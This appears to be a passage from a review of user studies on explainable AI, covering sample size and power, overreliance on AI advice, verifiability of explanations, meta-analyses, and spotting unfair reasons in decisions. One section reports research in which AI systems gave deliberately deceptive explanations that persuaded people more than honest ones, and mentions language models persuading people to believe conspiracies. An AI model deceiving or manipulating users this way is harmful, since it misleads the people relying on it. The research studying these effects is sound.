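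## What a small sample can and cannot show

A study with too few participants can settle very little, even if it has a sound answer key, both kinds of refusal and a placebo group. Twenty participants who saw the feature weights may do better than 20 who did not see them just because the first group happened to include more careful readers. Chance differences like this shrink as groups grow, but studies of explanation aids often have small groups.

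### How many people take part

Many papers on explanation methods have no participants. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database of academic work. Only 253 used terms that suggested testing with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had done any. That share is probably too low, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" but left out "user study", a very common name for such tests. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

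User studies vary widely in size. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Experiments in which each person saw only one condition usually had at least 30 participants, and one had 1,250. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covered 121 studies with an average of 95 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Only two of these studies reported using people with no knowledge of the field concerned, so few were clearly about lay users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that about half of the quantitative studies, 21 in all, had 16 or fewer participants. Six of those 21 listed this as a limitation.

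Samples are small largely because of cost. *It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations, which are short prompts meant to make people question an AI's suggestions, on 12 people per condition. Detecting even a large effect reliably would have taken about 26 per condition, which the researchers considered too expensive. Habit probably plays a part too. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined everything published in 2014 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. The most common sample size was 12, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 participants. Researchers testing a new tool also have no earlier results from which to estimate how much it might help, so they can't easily calculate how many people they need. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) analysed 220 user studies. Most gave no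 reason for their sample size, and most of the papers drew conclusions about people beyond the population they had studied.

Lay users are easier to recruit than radiologists, particularly online. Excluding outliers, the CHI studies averaged 18 participants in person and 197 remotely. A researcher who wants to watch people work through a loan file in a laboratory will still usually have fewer participants than an online study would.

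### Fourteen right out of twenty

Suppose 20 people with the feature weights each judge one refusal, and 14 of them (70%) give the correct verdict. The true success rates reasonably compatible with this result run from about 46% to 88%, which is the exact 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 46%, 14 or more correct verdicts would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, 14 or fewer would be equally rare. The interval includes 50%, the success rate expected from guessing, so the result doesn't rule out guessing. If all 20 people tossed coins, at least 14 would be right about 6% of the time.

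With 140 correct verdicts from 200 participants, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%, which excludes the rate expected from guessing. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many.

Comparing two groups takes even more people because both results are uncertain. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. If half of the unaided participants judge a refusal correctly, a study with 20 people per group reaches 80% power only if the aid raises that share to at least 90%. A rise from 50% to 60% could matter a good deal to a bank with thousands of applicants, but detecting it with the same power takes about 390 people per group.

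Small samples are a bigger problem when a study has to measure hits and false alarms separately. In the loan study imagined earlier, the aid raised hits from 50% to 70% and false alarms from 20% to 38%, with no gain in discernment. If each person judges one justified and one unjustified refusal, detecting each rise with 80% power requires nearly 100 people per group. With 50 per group, the chance of detecting each is about half. If the two results are independent, roughly one such study in four will find a significant rise in hits but not in false alarms, and the resulting paper may well claim that the aid works.

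Recent online experiments often have groups of about 50. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), on predictive policing, planned for 179 lay users in four groups and analysed 180. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), on explanations of credit limits, planned for 318 in six groups and analysed 316. Both planned sample sizes were calculated by assuming a "medium" effect, in which the spread between the group averages is a quarter of the spread within groups. This size is a convention and doesn't predict the effect of an explanation aid. If an aid raises the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 60%, a comparison of two groups of 53 people who give one verdict each will miss the improvement more than 80% of the time.

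Groups of 50 can reveal smaller differences with a finer measure. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how much of an explanation was correct, and calculated that 50 people per group would give 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. It compared people's accuracy scores, which vary less from person to person than single verdicts do, and tested for a difference in one direction only.

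### Many answers from few people

The obvious remedy is to have each participant judge more refusals. If 20 people judge 10 each, the study has 200 verdicts, but they don't carry as much information as verdicts from 200 people. Someone who overlooks the postcode penalty in the first file will probably overlook it in the fourth. The within-person correlation ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. For n people who give m answers each, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is:

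Effective answers = n × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 20 people each judge 10 refusals, and the correlation between verdicts from the same person is ρ = 0.2, their 200 verdicts are equivalent to about 71 independent ones (200 / 2.8). If 140 of the 200 are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 81%, wider than the 63% to 76% that 200 separate people would give. Adding more refusals per person soon stops helping. With 100 refusals each, the 20 people would give 2,000 verdicts, equivalent to about 96 independent ones, and no number of refusals could raise that above 100.

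Testing the same people with and without the aid reduces the effect of differences between them, but what they learn from the aid may carry over to the test without it. Even with this design, Caine calculates that an experiment with 17 participants, the average for those run in person at CHI, has only a 49% chance of detecting a large effect. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the standard formula gives 49% for a difference of half a standard deviation, which is usually considered medium. The chance of detecting a large effect would be higher.

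A study can badly miscalculate the sample size it needs. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a loan-approval game with no explanation or one of three kinds, so at least one of the four groups had three people or fewer. Sunny claims that 15 people were enough to detect medium effects at a 1% significance level. But *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which also planned for a medium effect in four groups and used a slightly looser level of 1.25%, calculated that it needed 244 people.

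Sunny reports that average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one, and that the difference was significant at the 5% level. The published averages and standard deviations don't seem to support that significance. If the 15 participants were split as evenly as possible between the groups, the usual test statistic is between 2.4 and 2.7, and significance requires about 3.6. Counting each participant's ratings of the game's two AI systems as ratings by two different people would be one way to reach significance. The paper does call its results exploratory.

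### Few decisions, many people

A study with 1,000 participants but only four loan files gives little evidence of how well explanations would work on other files. If the fault in all four is as plain as "postcode −15" in a short list of weights, the explanations may look excellent, but they might be useless for a file in which the postcode penalty is the ninth of 20 weights.

Suppose the aid raises the share of correct verdicts by 10 percentage points on average, but its effect varies across files with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a study uses four files picked at random, its estimate of the average effect will typically be about 7.5 points off from this variation alone (15 divided by the square root of 4). With 25 files, it will be about 3 points off. Recruiting more people does not reduce this error. A better plan is to prepare a large pool of files and give each participant a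 different random selection, so that nobody has to judge them all.

Researchers seldom plan the number of items as carefully as the number of people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which tested whether automatic quality scores for explanations match people's ratings of them, is an exception. It treated the explanations as its sample. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, it had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, which used a single story about a rejected applicant, can't establish how people would react to rejections in general.

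### Lucky successes and empty nulls

Suppose an aid really raises the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 60%, and many research teams test it with 20 people per group and one verdict each. Only about one team in 12 will get a significant result in the aid's favour. Among those teams, the average reported gain would be about 38 points, nearly four times the real one, because only a large gain is significant in a sample this small. If 10 of the 20 unaided participants are right, for example, at least 16 of the 20 aided ones must be right, an apparent gain of 30 points.

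Published small studies can overstate an effect even when nobody cheats. A small study needs a large observed difference to reach significance, so when the real difference is modest, a result is significant only if chance has inflated it. If journals then prefer significant results, readers will see these inflated results and few of the others. Pooling published studies in a meta-analysis doesn't fix this if the nonsignificant ones were never published.

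A small study that finds no significant difference can also mislead readers. Suppose 10 of 20 people are right without explanations and 13 of 20 are right with them. The difference isn't significant, so the team may write that explanations had no effect. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +45 percentage points, so explanations could be harmful or extremely useful. *It makes you think* found differences of nearly half a standard deviation on its questionnaires, but with 12 people per condition, it had 80% power only for differences of 1.2 standard deviations or more. The paper acknowledges that the study was too small to detect moderate effects.

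Showing that an aid makes no useful difference takes a large study, and the researchers should decide beforehand what would count as useful. If two groups of 390 people each get about half the verdicts right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +7 points, which rules out a gain of 10. When the groups can't be made larger, repeating the study helps somewhat. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) reports a study that was run twice because the classes couldn't be enlarged. It looks for trends that appeared both times, but warns that it may still have missed a small effect.

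### A pilot with 58 people

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, ran a pilot for the loan research that led to their 2022 study. They showed 58 people, in three groups, two refused applications each, one from a man and one from a woman. The groups got the same explanations as the three better-informed groups in 2022, ranging from the factors alone to the full set with counterfactuals. Like the later study, the pilot measured perceived fairness and trust, not whether people could detect unjustified decisions.

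Average ratings for procedural fairness were 3.28, 3.40 and 3.91 out of 5 in the three groups. The differences were significant (p = 0.035), meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 3.5% of the time. But they were no longer significant at the 5% level when the researchers took participants' gender into account. A finding that depends on such a choice is too unreliable to build further conclusions on. Schoeffer and colleagues urged "utmost caution" about all their numbers because the sample was so small, and announced a larger study.

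The results for informational fairness were stronger (p < 0.001). The much larger 2022 study also found effects on informational fairness and trust, but they were smaller. In the pilot, people who received all the information rated informational fairness 1.13 points higher than those who saw only the factors. In the larger study, the gap was 0.75 points, about two-thirds as big. The gap in trust was less than half as big, at 0.41 points compared with 0.91 in the pilot.

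The smaller gaps in the second study are what one would expect if the pilot had overestimated the effects, but they don't prove that it did. With about 19 people per group and the spread of ratings seen in 2022, each gap in the pilot was uncertain by about 0.67 points either way. Both later figures fall within that range, so the studies don't contradict each other. Anyone who had relied on the pilot's figures to plan the second study would have recruited too few people, especially to study trust.

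The written comments may be the pilot's most useful result for research on spotting bad decisions. Most participants considered gender the least appropriate factor, and many also objected to education and the property's location. One wrote, "It shouldn't matter where the property is located." So some lay users question a factor that could serve as a proxy, at least when asked whether the factors are appropriate. A larger trial could plant a penalty for certain areas in half of the refusals and count hits and false alarms.

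### What each size can support

Small studies are very good at finding faults in a tool. If a label confuses 30% of users, there is a 99% chance that it will confuse at least one of 12 participants. The designers can then fix the label before they spend money on a study with 800 participants. But a sample of 12 can't show how common a problem is. If four of the 12 misread the label, the true share of users who would misread it could be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

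Small samples can also reveal how people reason. When someone reads "postcode −15" aloud and says that the bank must know which areas are risky, the researcher learns about reasoning that a count of wrong verdicts would not show. Interview studies need few people for this. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) lists eight comparable studies, with a median of 11 participants. A small study can also help researchers design a larger one. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment on how an AI's answers change people's minds, used a pilot with 57 people to simulate studies of different sizes. In the simulations, 300 people gave more than 80% power, and the final sample was 304.

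Caine argues that no particular size makes a sample valid. Each extra participant adds information, though less as the sample grows, and small first studies of a new technology can be good value for money. She also argues that small studies in particular need replication. This seems a fair defence of small samples, provided researchers don't draw conclusions that require larger ones.

The table assumes one verdict per person, 80% power and an unaided success rate of 50%.

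| People per group | Smallest rise it can reliably find | Reasonable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| About 12, no comparison group | None | Where the tool confuses people, and how some of them reason |
| 20 | To 90% | Whether the aid has a dramatic effect |
| 50 | To 77% | Whether it has a large effect |
| 93 | To 70% | Whether it has a moderate effect, with a rough idea of its size |
| 390 | To 60% | Whether it has a modest effect, or none that matters much |

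A large sample doesn't make up for a poor question, however. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations just asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

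## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

The easiest fault to introduce in an experiment is a wrong answer, such as a price that is far too high or a route that runs through a wall. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. If people can only accept or reject an output, someone who rejects 30% of the wrong ones overrelies on the other 70%.

Because these experiments need questions with clear correct answers, many use tasks about apartments, meals or puzzles instead of decisions about people. These tasks show how people treat an answer that the facts don't support, but not whether they would notice an unfair reason such as the bank's postcode penalty.

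### More explanation, more agreement

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Three of the experiments used New York prices and this formula:

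Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the formula and how it produced each price, while others saw only the price. Two more groups had a longer formula with eight features, which only one of the groups could see. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged ten ordinary ones and two unusual ones. For each apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

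The oddest apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. People who saw the formula could see how much the bathrooms added, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other odd apartment was real and had sold for $649,000, but the short formula priced it at $1,190,000. People without a model came closer to the sale price than people who had one.

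People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it, but they didn't use that understanding to catch its mistakes. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the eight-feature formula gave estimates further from the model's predictions than the other groups did, although following the predictions would have made them more accurate on average. People who saw a formula therefore seem to have become worse at telling good predictions from bad ones, rather than more ready to agree with the model in general, though this rests on comparisons the researchers had not planned in advance.

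Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a message beside the odd apartments that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again followed the model more closely than those who didn't see it, but with the message the two groups didn't differ significantly. The message is easy to add, but it appeared only where the model was about to fail. A bank could copy it only if it already knew which kinds of applicants its system handles badly.

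*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) addressed a different problem in earlier research. In studies where explanations had made people more accurate, the AI was usually far better at the task than the people were, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their scores. The researchers therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people. The 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

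The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the influential words, and for the test questions it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score. On the beer reviews, people with the confidence score got 89% right and people who also saw the AI's highlights got 88%. Both groups did better than people alone (82%) and the AI alone (84%).

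These averages combine two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With 42 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, a gain of 2 percentage points on the right ones and a loss of 10 points on the wrong ones would roughly cancel out. An explanation that makes people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong, changes their response bias but barely changes their total accuracy.

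On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on its mistakes by 5% compared with showing the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who may have learned to ignore the AI, since they found out after every review whether they had been right. The difference could also be due to chance in the choice of items. Each set of reviews contained only eight AI mistakes, the test contained seven, and everybody judged the same ones.

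Showing the case for the AI's second-choice answer as well seemed to help a little. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting both positive and negative words led to less overreliance than highlighting only the words supporting the AI's answer. The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve, possibly because doubting an answer doesn't tell people which one is right.

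### The effort of checking

People may rely too much on an AI because they don't examine its explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely assess each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. The mere presence of explanations can then make the AI look competent. If so, forcing people to think when they make a decision should reduce this overreliance.

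In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that didn't need replacing.

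Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three slower designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Explanation at once | Slower designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
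| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

People working alone found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. When they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, they found it in 8% of those meals. The three slower designs reversed less than half of this drop. They didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

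Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the slower designs, so people must have done slightly worse with them when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% when they saw the explanation immediately. Gaining 19 points on the AI's mistakes while losing 5 on its correct suggestions still looks like better judgement, and not only more reluctance to follow the AI. But people tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted most. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, the slower designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

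The experiment showed that the way people received the explanations mattered. It can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced overreliance, because it reported no results for people who saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, give a more flattering account of the same behaviour. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and often decide that checking isn't worthwhile. An explanation doesn't help them if checking it takes as long as doing the task. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

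They tested this with mazes with four exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. In their first study, 340 people solved mazes with or without the highlighted path. On small mazes (10 × 10 squares), the path made no difference to overreliance, and on medium ones (25 × 25), the researchers found no clear effect. On large ones (50 × 50), it reduced overreliance, and people also chose the right exit more often. This gain in accuracy suggests that people hadn't merely become more suspicious of the AI.

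The form of the explanation mattered as well as its content. On the medium and large mazes, 170 other people who got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") overrelied more than people who saw it highlighted. They did no better than people who got no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. With so few people, the rate in general could still be as high as about 22%.

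In a fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved, and they overrelied less at the higher rate. Simple arithmetic shows why they might. If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. In general, checking pays when

effort of checking < chance that the output is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong output

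This inequality is less encouraging for a bank reviewer. If only one refusal in 50 is wrong and the harm falls on the applicant, the right-hand side is tiny for the reviewer even though the stakes are high. A better explanation can reduce only the left-hand side.

### The verification argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this idea into a general claim about when explanations help people use an AI's advice to make decisions. The argument has five steps.

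1. An explanation is worth having if it helps a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Otherwise one could simply use the better of the two.
2. To beat both, the person has to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting everything gives her the AI's accuracy, and ignoring everything leaves her with her own.
3. She can separate right answers from wrong ones only if she can verify them, which means finding out whether a given answer is correct.
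4. Without help, verifying an answer takes about as much work as solving the problem. The explanation has to make it cheaper.
5. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't reveal whether the answer is correct.

They conclude that most explanations won't help. The exceptions resemble a well-known class of computer science problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may require a vast search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. A highlighted path through a maze is similarly easy to check. A valid path confirms that the exit is right, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the exit is wrong, because another route may reach it.

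Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 it didn't, and the person and AI together never beat the better of the two working alone. These included results on lending, pretrial detention and predicting reoffending, where the explanations listed the importance of each feature. In three more, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the pair beat both, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification, and the pair always did better than either the person or the AI alone.

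This pattern may be too neat. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allow verification, and someone who already knows an experiment's result may find it easier to call a successful explanation verifiable. One of the five successes, an experiment with the trivia game Quiz Bowl, is also doubtful. The earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote, lists what appears to be the same experiment as one where a person working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone.

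The argument fits the maze results well and explains why the apartment formula didn't help, since knowing that a bathroom adds $350,000 doesn't tell people what an apartment is worth. But the argument doesn't explain why the formula made people worse at correcting the model. Explaining that requires something like the distraction that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose.

The meal experiment shows that making an explanation easy to check isn't enough. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could compare the list with the photograph and see that the main source of carbohydrates was missing. Hardly anyone benefited from this when the explanation appeared immediately. Fok and Weld can reply that they claim only that verification is necessary, and people who don't look can't verify anything. But then designers also need to get people to check the explanation.

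Fok and Weld's third step is the weakest, because people can sort good answers from bad without verifying any of them. Someone who learns that a system fails on unusual cases can reject its answers in those cases, as participants did when a message pointed out the odd apartments. The book reviews may be another example, if people learned from feedback when to ignore the AI. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees, and that an explanation can sometimes clash so obviously with common sense that people rightly disregard the answer. But their theory rules out less if it counts such partial evidence as verification.

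The first step also sets a standard that may be wrong for oversight. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer catches a third of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, she corrects about 17 errors and introduces about 28, so the pair is less accurate than the system alone. But if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval, and she reviews only refusals, her review may still be well worth having.

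In the loan example, the argument implies that an explanation can help the applicant catch a false entry in her file but not a wrong prediction about repayment. Fok and Weld also hold that it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning. That follows only if the fault is a wrong answer rather than the system's use of a forbidden reason.

### Explanations written by language models

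Language models explain their answers in prose that can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, and checking an explanation means checking each claim in it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to check factual claims, and compared the use of a language model's verdict and explanation with the use of passages from a search engine. People relied too much on the model's explanation when it was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

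Readers can check a claim against a passage from a trustworthy source, but they have to take a model's summary on trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports this distinction. It first had people think aloud as they used a model's answers, and found that explanations, inconsistencies within them and sources all affected how far people relied on the answers. It then found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the incorrect ones, while links to sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

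In signal detection terms, the explanations changed people's response bias, and the sources improved their sensitivity. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment also suggests that explanations change response bias. For a refused loan applicant, the closest equivalent of a source would be a link to the records behind each entry in her file.

People can also catch a wrong answer by noticing that its explanation contradicts itself. The 2025 study found that people overrelied less when they noticed such a contradiction. Noticing one requires careful reading but no outside knowledge. However, this method can't catch a wrong explanation that is consistent.

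The errors in these studies were accidental. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh, 2024) examined explanations that a model writes to mislead. In an online experiment, 1,192 people each made about 20 judgements of true and false news headlines, helped by an AI that labelled each headline true or false. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong label alone did. Neither a tendency to think things over nor the level of trust in AI necessarily protected people.

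People did find an explanation less credible when the reason given did not support the label. A lay reader can judge whether a conclusion follows from a reason by reading the two together, but needs outside knowledge to judge whether the reason is true. This suggests that people will catch illogical justifications much more often than false but coherent ones. The bank's written rationale about low income would easily pass a check of its logic.

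Better models could make this problem worse, because they are likely to contradict themselves less often even when they are wrong. Recent research on persuasion also gives some reason for concern. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and cites evidence that models persuade people by presenting large amounts of relevant evidence. Checking twenty claims takes far more work than checking two. However, these experiments test deliberate persuasion about public controversies, and someone reading about her own refused loan is more motivated to object and knows some of the facts better.

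### What the pooled results say

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People who know more than the system are presumably better at telling when to overrule it.

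The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that updates automatically (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It uses AI agents to find studies, select the ones that qualify and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and its October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

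*AutoAnalysis* also found that people improved more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is compatible with the experiments on overreliance, although it seems to contradict them. For example, suppose that people alone get 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, the AI gets 80 right, and its advice can be presented in two ways.

| Advice | Right AI answers people reject | Wrong AI answers people reject | Correct final answers | d′ |
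|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30% | 60% | 68 | 0.8 |
| Answer with explanation | 12% | 35% | 77 | 0.8 |

In this example, the explanation raises people's gain over working alone from 8 cases to 17, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They agree more often with an AI that is usually right, and catch 7 of its 20 mistakes instead of 12. A comparison with people working alone can't show whether an explanation has this effect or helps people catch mistakes. Comparing the person and AI together with whichever does better alone would be more informative, but *AutoAnalysis* reports no corresponding advantage for explanations in that comparison.

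The finding about explanations is also less secure than its p-value suggests. It comes from comparing different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or more accurate AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people working alone, possibly because disappointing results went unpublished. The pooled outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so participants in many of the studies were never asked to catch a wrong answer.

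## Whether explanations help people notice unfair reasons

People can sometimes catch a wrong answer without knowing how the system works, but to notice that a decision rested on a forbidden reason, they need to know something about what went into it. How easily they notice the reason depends on how openly the explanation shows it. A bank could tell an applicant outright that it refused her because of her ethnic group, list race among several factors, or list a postcode and leave her to work out what the postcode stands for.

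### A reason stated outright

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants had the easiest version of this task. Each of 209 people in the US read about Taylor, a recent graduate whom a company's AI system rejected for a job as a software developer. The rejection email gave one group no explanation, cited a lack of experience to another, and gave a third the reason "because you are a woman". Participants then rated the fairness of the decision from 0 to 6.

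The fairness rating was 1.91 points lower when the email cited Taylor's gender than when it gave no reason, and 2.50 points lower than when it cited her experience. The variance between the group averages was about 50 times what chance alone would produce (F(2,206) = 50.15). Citing experience may have made the rejection seem slightly fairer than giving no reason, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

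Two further experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were set in a hospital and had similar results. The system made an emergency patient wait because she was a woman or, in some versions of the last experiment, because the patient was African American. That experiment included kidney disease, for which doctors may lawfully consider race. Participants judged this lawful use of race about as unfair as the unlawful use of gender. Fairness ratings also depended on whether the patient later died, even though the system had made the same decision for the same reason.

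These results measure how people judge a reason they have already read, which is much easier than discovering one. Hardly any employer would write such an email. Lima and colleagues were studying blame, and they chose blatant wording so that everyone would regard the decision as discriminatory. They collected the fairness ratings mainly to check that the wording had worked. The result still matters for harder cases, because if people had not objected to the reason in this email, there would be little point in testing whether they can find the same reason in a chart.

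In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested whether explaining where an algorithm's discrimination comes from affects how fair people think it is. They told 716 people about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White ones. On scales from −3 to 3, participants rated the fairness of the outcome −1.41 and of the process −1.28 on average. Some participants also read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions, and others read both this and that it would repeat any biases in those decisions. Neither explanation changed the ratings.

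Information about the history of racial discrimination in hiring made White participants more critical of the algorithm and participants from other racial groups more favourable to it. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how biased people have been may make an algorithm look objective by comparison. All participants knew from the start that the scores were biased, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about past decisions would help someone discover a bias.

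### Race as one factor among several

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, came closer to testing whether people discover unfair reasons. In September 2018, they recruited 160 online workers to judge predictions about whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. The model considered race, age, the seriousness of the charge, and previous and juvenile convictions. One version, trained on the original records, rated African American defendants as riskier, other things being equal. The other was trained on records the researchers had altered to reduce that bias. Each participant saw one version and one of four styles of explanation. They judged six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction.

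Two explanation styles described the model as a whole. One showed the weight of every factor with plus and minus signs, and the other gave the percentage of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome. The other two styles were about the particular defendant. One listed the changes to his data that would have reversed the prediction, and the other reported how many identical past cases had ended the same way.

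To identify which predictions depended on race, the researchers changed each defendant's race, left everything else the same and checked whether the prediction flipped. Each participant judged two defendants whose predictions flipped and four whose predictions did not. A wider gap between the two sets of ratings therefore means that participants were better at spotting the cases that race had decided.

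Participants rated those cases as less fair, and they rated the version trained on the original records as less fair than the corrected one. The gap in ratings between cases was wider with the explanation styles that dealt with the particular defendant. In particular, it was significantly wider with the list of changes than with the plus and minus signs (p = 0.02).

The loan example shows why a list of changes might work well. For the applicant with 25 points, the list would include an income of 39, five and a half years in her job, or an address across the road. For the applicant with an income of 20 and a score of 11, it would include an income of 39 or twelve and a half years in the job, but no change of address, because moving would raise her score only to 26. The list therefore includes the postcode only when a different one would have changed the decision. A table of weights shows "postcode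 −15" in both cases, so readers have to work out for themselves whether it affected the outcome. The single counterfactual described earlier left out the postcode because it reported only the smallest change, whereas the version that Dodge and colleagues used tried every factor.

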